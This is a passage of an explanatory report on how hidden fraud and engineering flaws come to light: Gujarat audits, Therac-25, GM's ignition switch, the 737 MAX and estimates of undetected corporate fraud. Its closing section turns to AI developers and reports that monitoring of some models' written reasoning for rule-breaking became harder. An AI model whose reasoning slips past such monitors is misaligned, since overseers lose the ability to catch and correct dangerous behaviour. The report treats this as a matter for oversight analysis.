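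Most of the drop in cases probably reflects the SEC's choices, since companies are unlikely to have become so much more honest in a single year. The agency's leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, and a few important cases may be worth more than many trivial ones. The drop may also affect employees who might report fraud, because the SEC can pay a whistleblower only when it wins a case.

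### Paying auditors to tell the truth in Gujarat

Many regulators rely on private inspectors chosen and paid by the companies they inspect. The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat oversees about 20,000 factories. Since 1996, the factories most likely to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2012).

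Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system and left the rest to hire their own auditors as before. Under the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a week or so, without telling the factory in advance. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

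To measure how often auditors lied, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system. Auditors' reports there were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat readings to show that a factory met the legal limit. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about four-fifths.

The false readings tended to fall just under the limit. The table shows the share of readings for airborne particles that were between 75% and 100% of the limit, as reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a later account of the project.

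| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just under the limit, so some were probably making figures up. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

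The factories also polluted less. The researchers measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audits, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. One measure of organic waste in water fell by half on average. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of losing their electricity or being shut down.

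The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The higher fee may also have helped, although an auditor could have taken it and still invented the readings. Reports became more accurate after the bonus for accuracy began, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

A parallel experiment tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. Duflo and colleagues raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year at randomly chosen factories. The board then cited those factories more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as cutting off power. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was half the effect of the new audit system and could be due to chance. The board may have already known about the worst factories, and the extra inspections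 may have found minor violations at factories that had little to fear from a citation.

Company auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the company pays them even though independent directors now choose them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to finance. Investors can sue an accounting firm, whereas Gujarat's pollution board hardly checked the auditors' reports. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about whether a customer will pay.

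### What counts of exposures leave out

The factories in Gujarat reduced their pollution without any public scandal, so a count of exposures would not include the regulator's work there. It would also omit cases where an inspector finds a fault and the company corrects it quietly, or where a manager decides not to falsify the accounts for fear of an investigation. The SEC's 7% share is therefore weak evidence of how much fraud it prevents.

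*Assessing the objective function of the SEC against financial misconduct* uses an economic model to weigh the harm from misleading accounts against the cost of policing them. It concludes that the SEC's enforcement kept earnings manipulation close to the ideal level, and that a much harsher regulator would cost society too much. The result depends on how the model values those costs. The article appeared in 2025, before the steepest fall in cases.

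Regulators also confirm what others have found, as the laboratory inspectors did at Theranos. The SEC may often do the same, but the evidence is weak. Kedia and Rajgopal estimated that the SEC became involved after the restatement in about 89% of cases, but they assumed that its involvement started with the first public notice of charges if a company did not disclose when the SEC began to investigate. The true share may be lower, because the SEC's first inquiries are confidential and may have prompted some of the restatements.

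The SEC may be better at confirming a visible problem than at following up a private suspicion. *When are firms on the hot seat?* (2024) reports that investigations were more likely to end in public charges if they began with a public event or a breach of the rules, especially when the agency was short of resources. Investigations that began with private-sector scrutiny were less likely to end in charges. Private suspicions may be wrong more often, but Markopolos's was right, and he had no public event to point to until Madoff confessed.

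## Accidents and the investigations that follow them

Investors usually notice nothing wrong with false accounts until someone exposes the fraud, but an engineering flaw can injure people before anyone knows it exists. After an accident, someone has to suspect the product, connect the accident with similar ones, find the fault that caused them, and get the manufacturer or a regulator to announce it. Often nobody suspects the product, because most accidents involve a person who could have acted differently. If a driver was speeding or an operator pressed the wrong key, that seems to explain the accident, and nobody compares it with the next one.

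### The overdoses that the Therac-25's maker called impossible

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it needed a beam about 100 times stronger, which passed through a metal target and a filter before reaching the patient. If the strong beam came on while the target and filter were out of place, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

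*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six radiation overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, three of them fatal. During the first, in Marietta, Georgia, the patient told the technician, "You burned me", and was told that this was not possible. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and its engineers said it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, modified it and told customers that the machine was now safer. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a third, AECL answered that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents, although it knew about Hamilton.

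Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, describes the fourth overdose, on 21 March 1986 in Tyler, Texas. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and its display indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The machine often stopped, and she pressed the key to continue, as she usually did. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the audio link was broken, so she did not know that the patient was already trying to get up. He died five months later. Simulations later put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 rads prescribed.

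AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electric shock. An independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient and displayed the same message. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction. If she typed fast enough to correct the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software missed part of the change.

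The Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept using it while AECL revised its repair plan. A different software fault caused the sixth overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The next month, American and Canadian regulators told AECL to have customers stop using the machine for routine treatment.

Hager had an advantage over staff at the other clinics because he saw two overdoses with the same error message three weeks apart. The others had each seen only one when AECL assured them that the machine could not be at fault. Only AECL was in a position to connect the early cases, and it told at least two hospitals that there were no related cases.

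### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) began selling the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. Drivers soon complained that their cars stalled. GM treated this as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer and brake, though with more effort. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce the stalling by driving around a company parking lot.

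In July 2005 a 16-year-old driver died in Maryland when her Cobalt hit a tree and its airbags did not open. Her drinking and speeding seemed to explain the crash but not the airbags' failure. Two teenage passengers died in another Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. A state trooper who investigated that crash wrote in 2007 that the ignition switch had apparently moved to "accessory" before the impact, and he linked this to the airbags' failure. Both GM and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle safety, received his report, but neither acted on it.

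Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her Cobalt lost power on a wet road and slid into another car. Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, hired an engineer, Mark Hood, to examine the ignition switch. Hood took it apart and compared it with a replacement he had bought from a dealer for about $30. The two had the same part number, but the new one had a longer spring and plunger, so it took more force to turn. A GM engineer had approved the stronger version in 2006 without changing the number. GM's own investigators had been unable to explain why the airbag failures seemed to stop with later cars, because they believed the part had never changed.

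In April 2013 Cooper questioned that engineer under oath, and he denied knowing of any change. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled 2.6 million cars over the switch. It then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a committee that considered possible fixes and included engineers from different vehicle systems so that someone would recognise when a problem in one system affected another. But the engineers dealing with the stalls did not realise that a car's airbags would not fire with the ignition off.

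The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* summarises Valukas's conclusion that ignorance and delay were to blame, not a deliberate cover-up. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that he had produced "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and had left out reports of deaths and injuries that pointed to the switch as early as 2004. Valukas was also chairman of a law firm that worked for GM. In 2015 GM admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had failed to tell NHTSA about the defect from the spring of 2012, so ignorance does not explain the last two years of delay, even if it explains the earlier ones.

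### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down.

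Several people at Boeing knew parts of this before the aircraft carried passengers. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing was not required to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the airlines about the test, and the staff found no evidence that it did.

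In 2016 an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version of MCAS that March. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known about the simulator result, or that MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Boeing removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval.

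On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

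Data from the flight recorder soon led investigators to the sensor. On 6 November Boeing issued instructions for dealing with false readings but did not name MCAS. The FAA issued its own instructions the next day. It had deleted a reference to MCAS from the draft because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, and newspapers reported it within days. Most of the pilots who flew the aircraft therefore learned of both the flaw and the software itself through the first crash.

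Pilots, airlines and the FAA knew about MCAS four months before the second crash, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. If the risk per aircraft was constant, that is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The fleet grew from about 240 to 387 aircraft in the 132 days after the first crash, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash in that period.

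The estimate may have made waiting seem reasonable, but it assumed that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. Boeing's own test pilot had responded too slowly, and the FAA apparently did not know this. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew cut the power as instructed but could not raise the nose by hand, and apparently switched the power back on. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

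### What insiders knew in each case

| Case | Deaths | What people at the company knew before the first death | What they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 3 | Patients and hospitals had reported overdoses | The software faults |
| GM ignition switch | At least 13 by GM's count in 2014, 124 by its victims' fund | The switch turned too easily and cars stalled | That a stalled car's airbags would not open |
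| 737 MAX | 346 | MCAS used one sensor, and a test pilot had reacted too slowly | How these problems would combine in flight |

Only the Therac-25 clearly had a fault that nobody at the company recognised. The older Therac-20's software had the same error, but hardware locks had kept it from hurting anyone. A whistleblower could have revealed AECL's false reassurances but not the fault itself. At GM and Boeing, employees could have reported serious warning signs, but few if any of them understood the whole danger. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory, warned the head of the 737 programme about rushed production, but the committee's staff could not link it to either crash.

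Leveson and Turner point out that the Therac-25 was unusual because most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, not coding errors. The MAX fits this more common pattern, since MCAS largely did what its designers had specified. A test that only compares software with its specification cannot find such a flaw.

### Evidence from withdrawn medicines and recalled cars

Doctors are often the first to connect an injury with a medicine. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 (71%), the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. Randomised trials or reviews of several studies supported only 33 withdrawals (7%).

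The 71% probably overstates the role of individual reports a little, because the category also includes studies comparing patients who had a reaction with patients who did not. The researchers also recorded what evidence existed, which may differ from what persuaded the regulator. Case reports were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s but only 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group has just 26 medicines.

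The median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for medicines launched after 1960. Some of this apparent improvement may be due to the study ending in 2014. A medicine launched in 2005 could not show a 20-year delay by then, so the data include only the recent medicines that regulators acted on quickly. Countries also responded differently to the same evidence. Only 43 of the medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country.

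Vehicle recall data are less useful for showing who exposed a defect. NHTSA records whether its own investigation influenced a recall, and manufacturers start most recalls without one. The data therefore show who decided on the recall, but not whether a factory test, a warranty claim or a death first revealed the defect. GM itself decided on the ignition-switch recall, but Hood had already compared the two switches.

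### What investigators need

Investigators need records that survive the accident. Aircraft carry crash-resistant recorders, and divers recovered the Lion Air flight data recorder within three days of the crash. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, displayed a dose far below the real one, which misled the hospital. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. People can also tamper with records. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff had opened the crashed aircraft's maintenance files the day after the accident, when the airline should have sealed them.

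Investigators' independence matters because the company and its regulator may both have approved the design. In the United States the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents but does not certify aircraft, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. The FAA did have one, because it had certified the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised both the FAA and Boeing for emphasising the pilots' mistakes after the first crash.

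Investigators also need legal power to demand evidence, as inspectors do. No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole, and much of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuits. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, as the Meltons' did, but it ends if the parties settle. Lawyers in one Therac-25 case tried to question the programmer who wrote the software, but the case settled before they could.

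Reports of near misses can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names from each report, and the FAA normally does not punish an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Employees therefore have less to lose than most whistleblowers. But people report only what they notice and think important. The operator in Tyler had seen so many harmless malfunctions that another did not alarm her, and the Lion Air captain left out the detail the next crew most needed.

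### Harm that never forms a pattern

Even a perfect accident investigation comes too late for the victims, and many harmful flaws cause too few accidents to stand out. More than 30,000 people die on American roads each year, in a country with about 250 million vehicles. At that rate, a fleet of 2.6 million would be involved in over 300 deaths a year from all causes. The 124 deaths that GM's fund accepted occurred over about ten years, or roughly 12 a year. That was too few to notice in the total, so someone had to ask why the airbags had failed in particular crashes.

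A product's harm is similarly hard to notice when it causes an illness that is already common. Suppose a doctor's 200 patients normally have a total of two heart attacks a year, and a new drug doubles that to four. Chance alone would produce four or more in about one year out of seven, so the doctor has little reason to suspect the drug. Two cases of a rare liver disease would be much more noticeable. This may be one reason liver damage was the most common cause of withdrawal in Onakpoya and colleagues' data, at 18%.

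Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a randomised trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The trial could detect this because it compared patients taking Vioxx with similar patients taking a placebo. Without such a comparison, a drug can cause thousands of heart attacks that each look ordinary to the patient's doctor.

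## How much fraud is never detected

Undetected fraud is hard to count from individual cases. The American count includes only frauds that were detected, so its shares, such as the employees' 17%, could be the same whether all the detectors together caught nearly every fraud or only one in fifty.

To estimate the total, researchers need the *detection likelihood*, the probability that anyone ever catches a fraud that a company has committed. The rate of fraud then follows from an identity:

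rate of fraud = rate of caught fraud ÷ detection likelihood

*How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) illustrates how much estimates of misstatement depend on the share that gets caught. About 4% of listed American companies restate their accounts each year. That would happen if 4% misstated them and all got caught, or if every company misstated them and only 4% got caught.

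Even the rate of detected fraud is uncertain. Courts seldom establish fraud, so researchers count lawsuits, restatements or SEC actions instead, as Yust, Donelson and colleagues point out in *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*. The likelihood that a fraud is detected is much harder to estimate, because there is no list of undetected frauds.

### Andersen's former clients

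In their 2023 study, Dyck and colleagues looked for a group of companies in which nearly all fraud would have come out. They chose the clients of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After Enron, one of those clients, collapsed that autumn, the others had to find new auditors. The new auditors wanted to avoid another scandal, so they had more reason to look for fraud, as did reporters, short sellers and the companies' own directors.

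The researchers compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that it had not, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only frauds that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds, because they had already started.

The method assumes that fraud was equally common in both groups before the collapse, and that the scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If *F* is the share of companies with a fraud under way and *d* is the normal likelihood of detection, the share of companies caught is *F* among the former clients and *F* × *d* among the others. Dividing the others' share by the former clients' share cancels *F*, which nobody knows, and leaves *d*.

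For example, auditors helped to reveal fraud at 7 of the 353 former clients (1.98%) and at 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%). If 1.98% of the other companies also had such a fraud, there were about 48 cases among them, and only 14 (29%) came out.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct. They published the total number of cases and the ratio for each, which together imply the counts below.

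| Measure | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors helped to reveal | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The first estimate is very imprecise. With so few cases, its 95% range runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.73.

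For their best estimate, Dyck and colleagues pooled the first two measures, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts. Many class actions concern other matters. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that its revenue depended on price-fixing, which an auditor would be unlikely to discover. The pooled detection likelihood is 0.33 (95% range 0.24 to 0.45), so about two frauds in three stayed hidden.

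### From caught fraud to all fraud

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came out. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives an estimate of 10% for all such fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for restatements raises the figure from 13.5% to 41%. The 41% excludes clerical errors but includes many misstatements too minor to call fraud, and Dyck and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate of severe misreporting.

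The 10% figure comes from applying a pooled estimate to class actions. This is debatable because 168 of the 189 cases behind the pooled estimate are restatements, which the researchers say do not measure fraud. Using the class actions' own ratio of 0.47 would give 7%. The researchers have a reason not to use that ratio, since the scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed frauds like the one at Sotheby's, which would make 0.47 too high. But their choice assumes that hidden price-fixing is about as hard to detect as a false balance sheet. The published range accounts for chance in the Andersen comparison but not for this assumption.

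The estimate also changed as the researchers revised their work. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues concluded that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one in seven large companies was committing fraud.

The same comparison for 7,553 smaller companies gave a similar detection likelihood for restatements, 0.42. For class actions it was only 0.29, probably because lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

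### Were Andersen's clients already worse?

Suppose Andersen's clients committed *k* times as much fraud as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed a share *c* of it. The true detection likelihood is then

*d* = *k* × *c* × measured ratio.

The study sets both *k* and *c* to 1. If *k* were 1.5, the detection likelihood would rise from 0.33 to 0.50 and the estimated rate of fraud would fall from 10% to about 7%. If instead *c* were 0.8, the detection likelihood would fall to 0.27 and the estimated rate would rise to about 13%.

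Dyck and colleagues found little sign of a high *k*, despite Andersen's reputation. Andersen clients' M-scores and F-scores for 1998 to 2000 were no more suspicious than those of other companies. Rates of caught fraud in those years were also similar, but that is weaker evidence because a lax auditor would allow more fraud and catch less of it. Earlier research had found more earnings management among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, but leaving out all Texas companies barely changes the results.

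Leaving out communications and transport companies has a larger effect. Andersen had unusually many of them as clients, and telecommunications companies were failing at the time for reasons unrelated to their auditor. Without this sector, the detection likelihood for fraud that auditors revealed doubles from 0.29 to 0.59. Judging by the counts, four of the seven Andersen cases came from it. Dyck and colleagues describe their results as substantially unchanged, which is true for restatements (0.36) but not for fraud that auditors revealed.

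### Did the scrutiny catch everything?

The scrutiny of Andersen's former clients almost certainly did not expose every fraud. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of the clients that left Andersen kept the same audit partner, who moved to the new firm with them. These partners had little reason to reopen accounts they had already approved. The Enron and WorldCom scandals also made auditors everywhere more careful, so detection at the other companies was probably better than normal. Both problems make the measured ratio too high and the estimated rate of fraud too low, which is why the researchers call their 10% a lower bound. That holds only if Andersen's clients were no more prone to fraud than other companies.

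The method can also overestimate undetected fraud. A new auditor may insist on restating a judgement that was merely debatable. The method would count that restatement as newly exposed misconduct, which would raise the estimate of how much similar misconduct stayed hidden elsewhere.

The comparison also covers only about two years. If another company was hiding a fraud in 2001 and it came out in 2005, it counts as undetected, so the extra scrutiny may just have exposed some frauds sooner. If so, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer cases left to find from 2004 to 2006. Restatements and SEC releases were about equally common in both groups during those years, which suggests that the scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. But new frauds that began after 2001 could have masked a difference.

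### What fraud costs shareholders

To estimate the cost of fraud, Dyck and colleagues combined their rate of fraud with other researchers' estimates of what each fraud costs. For detected frauds, they used a loss of 25% of the company's market value. This figure comes from *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008), which studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued. Most of the loss comes from damage to the company's reputation, which makes customers, suppliers and lenders less willing to deal with it. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per company.

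For undetected frauds they used 10.9%, the amount by which companies with high M-scores trailed those with low scores over a year. The average fraud therefore costs

0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9% = 15.6% of market value.

With 10% of companies committing fraud, the total loss is 1.6% of the value of all shares each year, or $254 billion in 2004 and $830 billion in 2021. On these figures, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which cost companies about $20 billion a year to follow, would pay for itself if it reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9%.

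These totals are much less reliable than the detection likelihood. Most companies with high M-scores are honest, so the 10.9% may partly reflect weak businesses. If false accounts had inflated the price, part of the later fall would correct that price without destroying value. The calculation also appears to count the 25% loss once for every year of a fraud, although the price collapses only once. The class-action frauds lasted 1.9 years on average, and spreading the loss over those years would lower the total from 1.6% to about 1.2%. However, the estimate leaves out losses to lenders, suppliers and employees when a fraudulent company fails.

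Frauds also vary widely in size, which an average doesn't show. *Fraud Power Laws* examines 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected intentional manipulation. It fits a power law to the misstated amounts, a pattern in which a few very large cases can account for much of the total. If large frauds are easier to catch, the two-thirds of frauds that stay hidden could involve much less than two-thirds of the money.

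### Asking finance chiefs

Finance chiefs might know about manipulation that never becomes public. For *Earnings quality* (2013), Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 finance chiefs at public companies, who thought that about 20% of companies manage their earnings in any given period. The question covered more than fraud, and their later paper, *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (2016), explains that these companies distort their earnings while still following accounting rules. The 20% figure therefore doesn't show a high rate of hidden fraud. The answers are also guesses about other companies, which a finance chief knows mostly from the outside.

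The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Fraud costs public companies an estimated 2.5% of revenue* (2025) reports a more recent survey in which 369 participants, half of them employees of public companies, estimated the total cost of fraud at 2.5% of revenue, compared with 1.06% for known fraud. The difference is their guess at the cost of undetected fraud.

### Models of committing and catching fraud

Large companies might get caught more often because they cheat more or because more people watch them. An ordinary statistical model of caught fraud can't separate these explanations. Wang's 2013 article *Corporate Securities Fraud* used a bivariate probit, which estimates together the probability that a company commits fraud and the probability that someone detects it. Multiplied together, the two must match the rate of caught fraud. Separating them requires a factor that affects only one, such as an event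 that draws attention to an industry after the frauds there have begun. If that event also changes how many companies cheat, the estimates are wrong.

An earlier study by Wang and two colleagues used this approach on companies that had recently gone public. Dyck and colleagues read its results as implying that 10% to 15% of these companies committed fraud. In *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024) re-examined three older studies of restatements with the same approach and argue that researchers should consider using it routinely.

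Zakolyukina modelled how a chief executive decides whether to misstate earnings. In her model, he can overstate profits to raise the share price, and he gains if he leaves while the price is still high, but he risks a penalty if someone detects the misstatement. She searched for the values that made the simulated executives behave most like real ones, using data on pay, share prices and restatements from 2003 to 2010. She estimated the chance of detection at 2.95% a year, which is 1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵, or 13.9%, over five years. With so little risk, 60% of the model's executives misstate earnings at least once. Dyck and colleagues attribute a figure of 73% to her, but the published article gives 60%.

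Celentano, Choi and Coyle (2026), in *Consequences of Misreporting*, assume a different motive, that companies inflate their profits to raise money more cheaply. Using data for 2003 to 2019, they estimate that a misreporting company has a 2.1% chance of being caught each year. Companies were caught in 0.8% of company-years, and dividing 0.8 by 2.1 implies that 38% of companies are misreporting at any time. In their simulation, companies are caught in 1.0% of company-years and about 49% misreport. When the chance of detection is this small, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the rate of caught fraud changes the estimated share of companies misreporting by about ten points.

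These yearly chances are far lower than the Andersen study implies. At 2.1% a year, a company would have to misreport for 19 years to have a one-in-three chance of being caught. The models count only restatements that look intentional, which partly explains the gap. But their estimates of how many companies cheat also depend on an assumption about what managers want, so a wrong assumption would change the estimated amount of hidden fraud.

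### Backdated options and sanctioned companies

Option backdating is a more direct test because outsiders could use public records to work out which companies had almost certainly misstated their profits. In *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019) identified companies with a 95% probability of having made material misstatements. Only 11.5% of them later restated their accounts. Among companies with a 99% probability, 16.1% did. Heavy press coverage had already warned boards about the problem, so the other companies had little excuse for not knowing about it. These percentages measure how often companies correct known kinds of misstatement. Outsiders may detect such misstatements more often, but the results suggest that counts of restatements miss a great deal.

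*The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation* (Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues, 2023) estimates that regulators eventually punish a still lower share, only 3.5% of the listed companies that start misreporting. It also estimates that 22.3% of listed companies misreport in an average year. Both estimates come from a model trained on companies that regulators had punished. However, the model ranks a punished company above an unpunished one just 78% of the time, so some of the companies it counts as misreporting may be honest ones that resemble guilty ones.

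| Study | Period | What it counts | Estimated share of companies | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | 1998–2005 | Alleged securities fraud | 10% a year | 33% |
| Dyck and colleagues | 1998–2005 | Misreporting, without clerical errors | 41% a year | 33% |
| Zakolyukina | 2003–2010 | Intentional misstatement | 60% of chief executives at least once | 13.9% over five years |
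| Celentano and colleagues | 2003–2019 | Intentional overstatement of profits | 38% at any time | 2.1% a year |
| Alawadhi and colleagues | Not comparable by year | Misreporting that regulators could punish | 22.3% a year | 3.5% ever punished |

Estimates of how common misreporting is differ by a factor of six, mostly because the studies define it differently. In every study, most misreporting goes undetected.

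### Do the old figures still apply?

The Andersen study covers a stock market boom, a crash and the start of a recovery. Its estimated rate of securities fraud peaks at 14.6% in 2000 and 2001 and falls to 7.0% in 2004 and 2005. But the researchers got these figures by dividing each period's caught fraud by the same detection rate, 0.33. If detection changed over those years, the true fraud rate would have changed by a different amount.

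Auditors have since exposed a larger share of frauds, following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, while the SEC has recently brought far fewer cases. *Everlasting Fraud* (2024) gives a reason not to expect steady progress. In its model, a regulator with limited resources concentrates on the worst offenders, so fraud rises and falls in waves across companies but never disappears. *Feels Like Fraud* (Parlier, Hermanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle over the past century, in which scandals lead to new rules, then a quiet period, then more scandals.

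A period with few exposed frauds could therefore mean that fewer companies are cheating or that fewer people are catching them. The estimates for 2003 to 2019 suggest that hidden misreporting remained common after the reforms, but they depend on models of managers' motives. Repeating the Andersen comparison would require another sudden event that put a large group of otherwise ordinary companies under intense scrutiny.

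## Flaws that an AI developer knows about

Fraud requires intent, so at least one person knows about every hidden fraud. But an AI model can have a dangerous flaw that nobody knows about, because its developer trains it on examples rather than writing its behaviour line by line.

A *known flaw* is one that someone at the developer is aware of. That person can tell a manager, a regulator or a reporter, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the test results. Employees, journalists and regulators can therefore expose a known flaw in much the same way as they expose false accounts. Nobody is aware of an *unknown flaw*, so nobody can report it, and only a test or a failure can reveal it.

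Companies sometimes know about only part of a flaw. Engineers at General Motors knew that cars stalled but not that the airbags would then fail. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had a similar problem in 2026. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs that a model is about to break a rule. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, mentions Korbak's work on why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. An employee could have reported that monitoring had become harder, but not any dangerous reasoning that it no longer caught.

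### What AI staff can see

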